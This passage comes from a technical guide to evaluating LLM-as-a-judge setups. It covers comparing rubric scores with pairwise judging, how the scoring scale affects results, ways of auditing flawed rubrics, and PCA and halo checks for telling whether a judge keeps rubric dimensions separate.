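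A related problem may have affected the results for harmful requests in RAND's study. The reference score was the number of people, out of three, who said the chatbot had complied, so it fell between the extremes only when they disagreed. A weighted average of nine subcriteria will often fall between the extremes even when all three agreed.

RAND's decomposition also had a language model rewrite the criteria and the algorithm set their weights from 85 artificial examples, so nobody can tell whether the splitting, the new wording or the weights made the results worse. A cleaner experiment would use the same criteria and weights throughout and vary only whether the judge receives the criteria together or one per call. It would collect human verdicts on each criterion and human overall scores, and measure the judge's error against both.

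### Rubric scores against comparisons

Splitting a rubric and judging answers in pairs are both alternatives to a single score. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric scoring and pairwise judging on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting an email to a client or analysing a deposition. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then judged the answers. For any one task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

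| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | .150 | .908 |
| Share of pairs in the intended order (ties count half) | .542 | .669 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlations exaggerate the difference between individual judgements because they pool about 51 comparisons per task, or 17 for each pair of quality levels. If 17 independent votes are each right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each vote is right 54.2% of the time. With three levels to rank, swapping two neighbours also cuts a task's correlation from 1 to .5. The gap of 12.7 percentage points in the second row is a better guide to the difference in accuracy between individual judgements.

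The researchers constructed the "true" order by counting an answer as better if its prompt had asked for a better answer, and they made the differences subtle on purpose. When GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighbouring levels, it preferred the supposedly better one 69% and 67% of the time. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the variation realistic, but nobody independently confirmed that each "excellent" answer was better than its "good" counterpart.

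The better answers were also usually longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote the lower-quality answers in 300 comparisons to reverse which answer was longer. From the change in preferences, they estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance is associated with length. Without that share, the comparisons' success rate would fall from .669 to about .56, close to the rubrics' .542. This adjustment may be too large, because a legal answer may be longer because it covers more. Still, the estimate gives a real reason to doubt that the lawyers were detecting quality.

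The rubrics may also have measured something other than the qualities the researchers varied, such as depth and nuance, because they were written to check for specific content. Answers from different quality levels earned the same points on about three quarters of criterion-level comparisons. Human scores were spread widely, so crowding at the top of the scale doesn't explain the result.

Penalties partly explain why GPT-5.4 did worse with rubrics than with comparisons, but they don't explain the lawyers' results. GPT-5.4 gave better answers more positive points, then took them away through deductions. Removing the deductions made its rubric rankings much better but changed little for the lawyers. Comparisons still had a higher success rate than rubrics for all eight models that Yang and colleagues tried as judges.

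Anand's study of chatbot benchmarks also found that comparisons separated systems more reliably but introduced position bias. Comparisons can't replace rubrics for every use, because a comparison can show that one contract summary is better than another even when both are too inaccurate to send to a client.

### The numbers on the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues asked 12 graduate students and six models to score the same 150 items, drawn from six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on every scale. The intraclass correlation (agreement form) between the average human score and the average model score was .853 for 0–5, .805 for 0–10 and .840 for 0–100.

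The small lead of 0–5 over 0–100 does not justify changing an existing rubric. When Li and colleagues reran two of the models at four temperatures, the 0–5 scale beat 0–10 in all eight combinations but beat 0–100 in only five. The best scale also varied by benchmark. It was 0–10 on MT-Bench and 0–100 on a test of sentence similarity, though each benchmark contributed only 25 items. Because the human raters changed scales too, some of the differences may come from them rather than from the models.

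The study also illustrates the danger of choosing a format by how closely the models agree with one another. That agreement was highest, by a tiny margin, on the 0–10 scale (.950, against .944 and .947 on the other two), where the models agreed least with people.

Li and colleagues also measured how well each model's scores on one scale matched its own scores on the others. Agreement averaged .94 for sentence similarity and .74 for MT-Bench. Some of the disagreement is random variation between runs, since the models ran at temperature 1. To isolate the effect of the scale, an experiment also needs to repeat the scoring on the original scale.

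Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, included that baseline in a study from November 2026. They reversed the numbering of the levels, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", and left the descriptions alone. A reversed score converts back by subtraction:

converted score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score

On a five-point scale, a reversed 2 becomes a 4. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same converted score in both directions, apart from noise. Each judge therefore scored every item with the normal rubric, with the reversed rubric and with the normal rubric again. The effect of reversal is:

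deficit = agreement between the two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a converted run

Accounting for the baseline, which is how often a judge repeats its own normal scores, can change which judge looks more robust to reversal. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score in both directions for 80.8% of items and GPT-5.4 for 81.9%. Gemma repeated its own normal scores 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 86.2%, so reversal lowered Gemma's agreement by about 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by about 4.

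The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 pairings of seven judges with five benchmarks, and above 2 points in 30, although the estimates for the three commercial models were much less precise. For six of the seven judges, the smallest effect was on the summaries' factual consistency, which the judge can check against the source article. The largest effect was on coherence or relevance.

These results show that judges respond to the numbers as well as to the descriptions. They don't show how wrong ordinary scores are, because judges were probably trained on far more scales where higher means better, and few teams would use a reversed scale. Averaging the normal and converted scores brought the judges closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, usually by a small amount. Averaging any two runs removes some noise, so this remedy should be compared with the average of two normal runs.

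The numbers also matter when their order stays the same. In another study from November 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen numeric ranges. They converted every score to a common scale:

normalized score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Compared with the 0–5 scale, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100, and 5.7% moved by more than 20. Rounding alone doesn't explain these moves, because rounding to the nearest whole number on a 0–5 scale shifts a normalized score by at most 10 points. Scores moved more often on tasks where the judge has more discretion, such as writing, than on tasks with checkable answers (19.9% versus 11.8%).

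The biggest shifts came with unusual ranges. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 58.5% of the judge's scores were 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100. On the 0–5 scale, 78.9% of its scores were the maximum, which converts to 100. The judge apparently gave 7.0 rather than 7.2 because 7.0 is a familiar round number.

Few people would choose such a range, but common scales also produced different averages. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot questions, the average was 97.4 on the 0–5 scale and 93.3 on both the 0–10 and 0–100 scales. A team that switched from 0–5 to either of the wider scales partway through a project could mistake that difference for a decline in quality.

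Telling the judge exactly what earns the maximum made scores much more stable on some tasks. With the 6.2–7.2 scale, this instruction cut the share of mathematics scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "excellent" is harder to recognize than "fully correct". Stronger judges' scores generally moved less. When Kim and colleagues switched from a 0–5 scale to a 0.74–1.48 scale, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% for the small Llama 3.1 8B.

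### Deliberately flawed rubrics

Changing the numbers leaves the rubric's meaning intact. A different kind of experiment damages the meaning on purpose, to see whether a quality check can detect the damage. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), an audit of medical benchmarks, defines common flaws in rubrics. Here are five of them, with examples for the online shop:

| Flaw | Example | What goes wrong |
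|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "The reply is reasonably friendly" | Each judge has its own standard |
| Non-atomic | "The reply is correct, brief and polite" | No clear verdict if only two of the three hold |
| Ungrounded | "The refund period is correct", with no help page attached | The judge has to guess the fact |
| Redundant | "The reply is accurate" and "The reply contains no errors" | One mistake costs points twice |
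| Hackable | "The reply cites three help pages" | Irrelevant citations earn points |

These flaws belong to the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi et al., 2026) tested whether numerical measures of a rubric's content could identify them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced one kind of flaw at a time into 60 expert-written rubrics for office and programming tasks, for example by merging half of the criteria or making them vague. This produced 720 flawed versions. GPT-5.5 then rated the originals and the flawed versions on 17 measures.

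One of these measures, the content validity ratio, dates from 1975. A panel of N experts votes on whether a criterion is essential:

content validity ratio = (votes for "essential" − N/2) / (N/2)

If four out of five experts call a criterion essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5, or 0.6. It ranges from −1 to 1. Making criteria hackable lowered this ratio more than any other flaw did.

A simple classifier used the changes in all 17 measures to name the flaw, and was correct 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, when asked to name the flaw directly, was correct 56.7% of the time and identified only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples and given the differences between each flawed rubric and its original, while Claude saw one rubric at a time. Someone who has just written a rubric, like Claude, has no clean original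 to compare it with.

Some measures of rubric quality can improve when the rubric gets worse. Merging several criteria into one raised the rubric's average relevance, because a merged criterion relates to more of the task. If a team let a language model revise its rubric to maximize relevance, the team would therefore tend to get fewer, vaguer criteria that are harder to score.

Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. However, GPT-5.5 played all five members of the panel that decided what was essential, so the result is a disagreement between human experts and a model. Their second finding, which depends less on fine rankings, is that in the average rubric an answer could fail the lowest-weighted essential criterion and still keep 95% of its score. Any team can check its own rubric for this by marking one essential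 criterion as failed and computing the total.

These experiments measured the rubrics, not the scores that judges gave with them, so a team still needs to find out whether a flaw makes the judge less accurate. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9% with rubrics that a language model had written without special care. GPT-4o is an old model now, but the result is a reason to include a condition without a rubric in any comparison of formats.

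### Predicting verdicts without the answer

A judge may also tend to pass criteria with one kind of wording and fail those with another, which none of these comparisons would reveal. Someone could then predict its verdicts without reading the answers. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Four models answered the conversations, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small judge, decided whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers then trained a text classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone.

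They scored the classifier by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on passes and on fails. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, because always guessing the more common verdict was right 78% to 89% of the time on the main data set, though its balanced accuracy is only .50. The classifier's balanced accuracy was .80 to .88, depending on which model had written the answers.

At least part of this predictability is harmless, because some criteria are so easy that nearly every answer meets them, while others ask for a rare detail that most answers leave out. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a study of rubrics in model training, found that 52.3% to 80.5% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group. Even a perfect judge's verdicts on such criteria would be predictable from the text of the criteria.

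To rule out difficulty as an explanation, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. Another small model, Mistral 7B, wrote one answer that was supposed to meet the criterion and one that was supposed to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in 37.7% of 493 pairs. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44.4% of pairs, and failed the first and passed the second in 17.8%. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion's meaning, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

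Some of these failures may come from Mistral, since a small model doesn't always write the answer it was asked for. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but they don't report how many a second reader would have accepted. A 7-billion-parameter judge is far weaker than the judges most developers would use today, so the percentages aren't a good guide to how other judges would perform.

The method, though, works for any judge, and a team that already has human verdicts can run it cheaply as a control:

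1. Collect the text of each criterion, the judge's verdicts and human verdicts on the same answers.
2. Divide the data by task, so that criteria from one task never appear in both the training and the test set. Put criteria with identical wording on the same side as well.
3. Train a simple text classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, and a second one to predict the human verdict.
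4. Compare the two balanced accuracies on the test set.

If both are .75, the criteria probably differ only in difficulty. If the classifier reaches .75 for the judge but only .60 for people, the judge may be reacting to the wording itself. Inconsistent human verdicts are also harder to predict, though, so a small gap is weak evidence. If the gap is large, the team can test the judge on pairs of answers, one that meets the criterion and one that doesn't, keeping only the pairs on which two people independently agree. If the judge gives both answers the same verdict in many of these pairs, it is not applying the criterion, however well its overall scores match the human ones.

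## Principal component and halo checks: whether the dimensions are separate

A judge may apply each criterion to the answer and still give nearly the same score on all of them. If the online shop's judge always gave accuracy and tone the same number, the tone column would add no information, and a total of the two would count one quality twice. Principal component analysis (PCA) measures how much the columns of a score table repeat each other, but it can't show why. The judge may be basing every score on one general impression, which is a halo effect, or the shop's accurate replies may also be its polite ones. Distinguishing these explanations requires other evidence, such as human scores or outputs edited to change only one quality.

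### Principal component analysis step by step

PCA starts from a table with one row per output and one column per dimension. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across outputs, then the next one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

1. Standardize each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a dimension scored from 0 to 100 would swamp one scored from 1 to 5.
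2. Correlate every pair of columns. The result is a square table, the correlation matrix, with 1s on its diagonal.
3. Find the eigenvalues of that matrix. Each one is the variance of one component, and together they add up to the number of dimensions. An eigenvalue divided by the number of dimensions is therefore that component's share of the variance.
4. Compare the eigenvalues with those of random data. Horn's parallel analysis generates several hundred tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns. A component passes if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the corresponding random ones.
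5. Read the loadings, which are the weights of the dimensions in each component. Roughly equal weights in the first component mean that it is a general score. A dimension with a weight near zero varies separately.

The squared weights add up to 1, so four equal weights are .50 each. Boustanifar and Mansouri applied the same reasoning to seven models' scores of one quality. For sentiment, the weights were .36 to .39, and equal weights would be .38.

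When four dimensions all have the same pairwise correlation, r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 3r and the other three are each 1 − r.

| | All pairs correlate at .9 | All pairs correlate at .3 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
| First component's share | 92.5% | 47.5% |
| Participation ratio | 1.2 | 3.1 |

The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues into a count of the dimensions that the table is effectively worth:

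participation ratio = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

It is 1 when one component explains all the variance and 4 when the four dimensions are uncorrelated. In the first column it is 16/13.72, or about 1.17, so the four scores per output carry little more than one score's worth of variation. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses a related measure, effective rank, to count the independent directions in a judge's scores. A common version, based on entropy, gives 1.4 and 3.6 for the two example columns.

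Parallel analysis alone would not distinguish the two rubrics. With 100 outputs and four dimensions, random data seldom produce a first eigenvalue above about 1.4, so only the first component is significant in both rubrics. Yet in the second rubric, more than half of the variance lies outside that component. Parallel analysis counts patterns that several dimensions share, so it doesn't count information unique to one dimension. A rubric can therefore have four useful dimensions even when only one component is significant.

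The meaning of a principal component also depends on what the table's columns are. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran a PCA on the scores of ten language models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Only the first component stood out when compared with 500 random tables. It explained 95.25% of the variance, and they conclude that most of the tasks measure one general ability. But they describe a table with tasks as rows and models as the standardized columns. In that layout, a dominant first component would mostly mean that tasks easy for one model are easy for the others.

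### What inflates the first component, and what hides it

Berriche and colleagues' models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.4. Pooling scores from such a mix can by itself produce a large first component. For example, four dimensions might each have a variance of 1 and correlate at .3 among the replies of any one model. If we pool equal numbers of replies from a strong and a weak model whose averages lie two standard deviations apart on every dimension, the gap raises every variance from 1 to 2 and every covariance from .3 to 1.3. The correlation rises to 1.3/2, or .65, and the first component's share of the variance rises from 47.5% to 73.8%, although neither the judge nor the rubric has changed.

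The remedy is to subtract each model's average on each dimension before computing the correlations, and to report the results with and without this step. If some prompts are much harder than others, the prompt averages need subtracting too. The pooled correlations are still useful for checking whether the dimensions rank the models differently, while the adjusted ones show whether a user can learn from the dimension scores what is wrong with a particular reply.

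Noise has the opposite effect. If the errors on two dimensions are independent, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If the dimensions have a true correlation of .9 and each has a reliability of .6, their observed correlation is .54. The first component's share of the variance falls from 92.5% to 65.5%, and the participation ratio rises from 1.2 to 2.1. An inconsistent judge can therefore appear to separate the dimensions better than a consistent one. Averaging several runs per output before the PCA removes much of this effect.

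Because the outputs affect these statistics so much, Zhu recommends also computing them on trusted labels for the same outputs. For the checklist coefficient KR-20, Zhu got .5223 from the judge's verdicts and .5231 from the correct ones, so the coefficient gave almost no information about the judge's errors. The same check works for PCA. A first component that explains 90% of the variance in the judge's scores is a warning about the judge if the figure for human scores of the same outputs is 60%, but not if it is 88%.

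Some studies use factor analysis instead, and the two methods answer different questions. PCA summarizes all the variance, including the noise in each dimension. Factor analysis splits every score into a part that comes from one or more hidden factors and a part peculiar to that dimension:

score on a dimension = loading × factor + specific part

When four dimensions all correlate at .3, a single factor explains 30% of each one's variance, but the first principal component carries 47.5% of the total. The component's share is larger because it includes some of the variance specific to each dimension. At a correlation of .9, the two figures are close, at 90% and 92.5%. Factor analysis is therefore better for estimating how much a general impression contributes to the scores, and PCA for deciding how many columns are enough to summarize the table.

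Factor analysis sometimes finds more than one factor in a judge's scores. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) applied it to 2,000 sets of scores that a language model gave to AI-written feedback for students, and kept five factors. With four factors, six of the quality measures belonged to none, and with six, one measure belonged to two. The choice of five therefore depended on how cleanly the measures fell into groups. Still, the judge's scores reflected more than an overall impression of how good the feedback was.

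### Five dimensions and a verdict on Arena-Hard Auto

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found a far more severe collapse on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot questions. A judge compared each model's answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. It made all six judgements in one call, each on a five-step scale from "much better" to "much worse".

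They first tested whether the verdict followed from the five dimension scores, using a regression:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

A second version added the squares and products of the scores. The better of the two left these shares of the verdicts' variance unexplained:

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
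| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained part as a failure to follow the rubric. But some of it may come from the judge following the prompt, which told it to think about how to weight the dimensions for each task. A judge that did so would give correctness more weight in a mathematics question than in a request for a poem, and a regression with one fixed set of weights can't capture that difference. A fairer test would state the weights in the prompt and check whether the verdicts follow them.

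The software also added error by recording a tie whenever it could not find a score in the judge's text. This happened to 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's scores in the runs without reasoning, which is too few to explain most of a 90% gap but enough to make DeepSeek's figures a poor guide to how a working judge combines dimensions.

In the second test, the rank correlations between most pairs of dimensions exceeded .93, averaged over the four judges. Feuer and colleagues don't specify whether they ranked individual judgements or the models' average scores, which affects what the figure means. Averaged over 500 questions, almost any sensible dimension would place OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, near the bottom and GPT-4 near the top. The regression results suggest that the correlations do use averages. If the five scores for a single answer were almost interchangeable, it would be strange for all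 five together to explain only a tenth of DeepSeek's verdicts.

Arena-Hard Auto then converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, in which the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. After this conversion, the linear regression explained 99.8% of the variance, and the version with squares and products explained 100.0%. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the conversion hides the underlying disagreement.

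The near-perfect fit is weak evidence for that conclusion because ratings are assigned per model, which leaves at most 12 rows of data, including the baseline. With 12 rows, even five columns of random numbers would explain 45% of the variance on average. The larger regression has 21 coefficients, so it would fit any 12 ratings perfectly. Averaging over 500 questions also removes most of the noise in single verdicts, and a plain mean might have fitted almost as well as the ratings did.

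Feuer and colleagues also propose an index that includes discriminant validity, which is the extent to which scores for different qualities really differ. It combines three measures for each dimension:

- **Cronbach's alpha** is high when the benchmark's questions rank the compared models consistently on that dimension.
- **The cross-loading ratio (CLR)** divides the dimension's loading on its own factor by its largest loading on any other.
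- **The heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT)** divides the average correlation between questions on two different dimensions by the typical correlation between questions on the same dimension, ignoring signs. A value near 1 means that the two dimensions are interchangeable.

Each measure is rescaled and limited to the range 0 to 1:

A = (alpha − 0.70) / 0.25

C = CLR − 1

H = 1 − (average HTMT with the other dimensions) / 0.85

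D = 2 × C × H / (C + H)

validity = (1 − share of missing scores) × (A + D) / 2

Only D measures separateness, and the index can be fairly high even when D is 0. A dimension with an alpha of .95 and an HTMT of .90 gets A = 1 and D = 0, so its validity is .50 even though it duplicates the others. Zhu also points out that alpha may rank judges wrongly even on one fixed benchmark, because clustered errors can raise it. D is therefore more informative when reported by itself.

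A dimension can also appear separate because judges ignore it in their verdicts. Feuer and colleagues give this as part of the reason conciseness did well on the index.

All four judges are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from January 2024, GPT-4o mini from July 2024 and the other two from early 2025. The percentages shouldn't be applied to current models, but the regression is easy to repeat on them.

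### Three scores for one quality in graded student work

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, October 2026) has a clearer unit of analysis, the individual answer. It examined 3,041 answers that computer science students at a Spanish university wrote for their regular assessments. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored each answer for coverage and accuracy, for justification and reasoning, and for terminology and clarity. Zhao and colleagues left a fourth dimension out of their regression because it had only two values. Across the answers, the correlations between dimensions ranged from .82 to .99.

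They then used the three scores to predict the teacher's grade and computed a variance inflation factor (VIF) for each dimension:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the dimension's variance that the other dimensions predict

| Dimension | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and accuracy | 15.1 | 44.6 | 17.3 |
| Justification and reasoning | 14.1 | 41.1 | 14.6 |
| Terminology and clarity | 3.4 | 4.4 | 7.1 |

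By a common rule of thumb, variance inflation factors above 5 are a problem. Qwen's 44.6 means that the other two scores predict 97.8% of the variance in its coverage score. The standard error of the coverage coefficient is 6.7 times (√44.6) what it would be if the dimensions were uncorrelated.

Regression coefficients are hard to interpret when the dimensions overlap. DeepSeek's terminology score was positively correlated with the teacher's grade, but its coefficient in the regression was −0.12. That coefficient reflects only the small part of the terminology score that doesn't overlap with coverage and justification, so it doesn't show that clear terminology lowers the grade.

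The separate scores also predicted the grade no better than the models' own total scores. Together, the separate scores explained 61% to 64% of the variance in the grade, depending on the model. The total scores, which also included the fourth dimension, explained 62% to 66% (correlations of .785 to .815).

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the dimensions mostly capture one underlying quality. They can't tell whether the graders caused this, because the teacher gave only one overall grade per answer. The answers themselves could be the cause, since students who don't know a topic tend to leave out facts, reason badly and misuse terms all at once. The answers also covered 50 questions of varying difficulty, which raises the correlations, as pooling strong and weak models does.

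Using a keyword search of the graders' written comments, Zhao and colleagues found that the teacher pointed out a misconception in 15.0% of comments and the models in 4.8% to 7.4%. Among the weakest answers, the teacher's figure was 31.5%, while the models stayed at 5% to 7%. The models may mainly check which points an answer mentions, which would tend to produce related scores on all three dimensions. This evidence is only suggestive, because a keyword search can miss corrections in unexpected words.

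### Halo or real correlation

Human scores on each dimension are the obvious reference, but people show halo too. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) uses 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, that 80 trained raters scored on ten aspects. The human scores for single aspects correlated strongly with the human scores for overall quality, so a model that judged only overall quality could reach a high correlation with the human scores for, say, logic. Correlation computed one dimension at a time therefore can't show that a judge separates the dimensions.

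Bannò and colleagues instead look at the profile of each essay:

relative score = score on one aspect − average of the essay's scores on all aspects

A judge that scores only from a general impression gives every aspect of an essay a similar score, so it can find the weak points only by luck. The three models tested, including GPT-4.1, tended to find relative weaknesses better than a single human rater did, so their scores carried some separate information. The human rater was better at finding relative strengths. The reference scores came from the 12 most consistent raters and were corrected for rater severity. Those raters gave the overall score first, so their general impression may have influenced their scores on the ten aspects.

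With several judges, a team can estimate halo without human scores. Psychologists have used the design, called the multitrait–multimethod matrix, since 1959. The idea is to correlate one judge's accuracy scores with another judge's tone scores, so that neither judge's private impression affects both columns. Suppose the results are these:

| Correlation | Value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and tone, same judge | .85 |
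| Accuracy and accuracy, or tone and tone, different judges | .80 |
| Accuracy and tone, different judges | .50 |

Dividing .50 by .80 corrects for the judges' ordinary disagreement and gives an estimated correlation of .63 between the qualities. The same-judge correlation of .85 is well above that, probably because of halo. The .63 estimate does not correct for any halo that the judges share, such as a common preference for long replies.

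Sunkavalli's essay audit, in which twelve judges scored each essay on five competencies, is the most careful attempt to measure halo directly. Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar also tends to score it higher than predicted on argument, its residuals correlate, and the average of these correlations is the measure of halo. Raw correlations between competency scores can't isolate halo, because good writers are good at most things. The raw correlations were .48 to .79 for the judges and .54 to .74 for trained human raters.

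On the Brazilian ENEM essays, the judges' halo averaged .26, ranging from .15 to .49. The comparison group was the trained raters of two of the English ASAP sets, whose halo was .00 to .07 on one set and .26 on the other. Compared with the raters' pooled value of .148, the judges exceeded Sunkavalli's preset threshold for "more halo than people" by only .016.

That comparison mixed two languages and two rubrics, so Sunkavalli had the judges score the English essays on the same traits that the raters had used. The result reversed:

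| | ASAP set 7 | ASAP set 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, range | .07 to .36 | .27 to .58 |
| Judges, median | .19 | .37 |
| The two trained raters | .36 and .47 | .53 and .59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two raters on either set.

The human raters' halo figures also rose, from .00–.26 when the model included only people to .36–.59 when it included the judges, although the raters' scores were the same. This is probably because the judges far outnumbered the raters, so the model's estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflected the judges' scores. A rater who thought an essay was better than the judges did would then have positive residuals on every trait, and the measure would count this disagreement as halo. The second comparison may therefore overstate the raters' halo. Sunkavalli regards the question as open and admits that the second check might not have been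 run if the first result had gone the other way.

Sunkavalli also tested a remedy that doesn't depend on the comparison with people. Six cheaper judges rescored 125 essays with a separate call for each competency. Halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from .31 to .16. Stronger judges may gain less, since all six Claude models in the audit already had halo values between .15 and .22 with a single call, but only one of them was in this test.

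Lower halo in this sense doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores. When a judge scores all dimensions in a single call, a score that happens to come out high can pull up the ones that follow. Separate calls make the random errors independent, which lowers the correlation between dimensions even if no score gets closer to the truth. To rule this out, a team could average several runs under each format and compare each dimension's scores with human scores for that dimension.

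Other findings favour scoring each criterion in a separate call. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had judges score stories and summaries on several criteria in one prompt, and changed the order of the criteria. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's place in the list, an effect that cannot occur when a call has only one criterion. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that judges often gave similar scores on all dimensions even when an answer was objectively weaker on some. The problem was milder in role-playing tasks, where the judges scored each dimension independently, than in creative writing, though the difference between the tasks may also have contributed.

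*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses per-criterion scoring as its main method, partly because of research on halo in human ratings that goes back to 1920. The arguments against per-criterion scoring are its extra cost and RAND's finding that splitting a rubric into criteria can move the total further from the experts' overall score.

### Damaging one quality at a time

The most direct test of halo is to edit a reply so that one quality gets worse and the others stay the same. If the edit changes a refund period from the correct 30 days to 60, the reply's accuracy score should fall but its tone score should not.

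Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, did this on a large scale. They designed 18 kinds of edit, such as misspelling words, swapping sentences or contradicting the source, and GPT-4 applied them to 1,000 short texts. Forty annotators checked a sample to confirm which qualities each edit should affect. With detailed definitions, their judgements matched the expected effects 94.4% of the time. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and edited texts on eleven qualities. These are some of the average drops:

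| Quality scored | After misspellings | After a contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Non-contradiction | 1.22 | 3.68 |
| Coherence | 1.16 | 2.91 |
| Informativeness | 0.61 | 2.52 |

Misspellings lowered the informativeness score, but only by a sixth as much as the grammar score. A contradicted fact lowered the grammar score by three quarters as much as the contradiction score, although the sentence was still grammatical. The confusion between dimensions therefore depended on the kind of error, with factual conflicts lowering every score and minor language errors having much less effect on the scores for other dimensions.

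The same data show the opposite failure. Swapping sentences should have damaged coherence, but the coherence score fell by only 0.15. PCA can't reveal this, because a dimension that responds to nothing may still look independent of the others.

GPT-4 detected the intended damage more often than GPT-3.5 but was worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. Telling a judge to consider only the stated criterion, to list the relevant problems first, or to check its own evaluation afterwards helped slightly and inconsistently. These models are from 2023, and current judges may do much better.

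A team can run a small version of the test on its own rubric:

1. Choose 50 outputs that score well on every dimension.
2. For each dimension, make a copy of each output with damage to that quality only.
3. Have two people check the copies without seeing the judge's scores, and keep those on which both agree that only the intended quality changed.
4. Score the originals twice and the copies once, in separate calls.
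5. Compute the average drop on each dimension for each kind of damage, and compare it with the average change between the two runs on the originals.

For each kind of damage, the score on the intended dimension should drop the most, and the other scores should change no more than they did between the two runs. If damaging accuracy lowers the accuracy score by 2.0 points and the tone score by 1.2, tone has fallen 60% as much as accuracy. The original outputs should be good, because a score already at the bottom of the scale can't fall. Deliberate errors are often more obvious than natural ones, so a judge may keep the dimensions separate when a date is glaringly false but not when a sentence is slightly misleading.

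### What to do with a collapsed rubric

The right repair depends on why the dimensions move together.

| Evidence | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores correlate as strongly as the judge's, and edits change only the intended score | The qualities go together in these outputs | Merge the dimensions for ranking, or report one score |
| The judge's scores correlate more strongly than people's, or edits spread to other scores | Halo | Score each dimension in a separate call and test again |
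| People also disagree about which dimension an edit affects | The definitions overlap | Redefine the dimensions and test again |
| The scores stay entangled after these repairs | The judge can't separate the qualities | Report one score and leave the diagnosis to people |

Redefining dimensions works best when each one depends on different evidence. In the shop's rubric, "helpful" and "useful" would overlap whatever the judge did. For "every statement matches the help page" and "the reply acknowledges the customer's problem", the judge has to look at different things, and two people can check whether the judge scored each one correctly.

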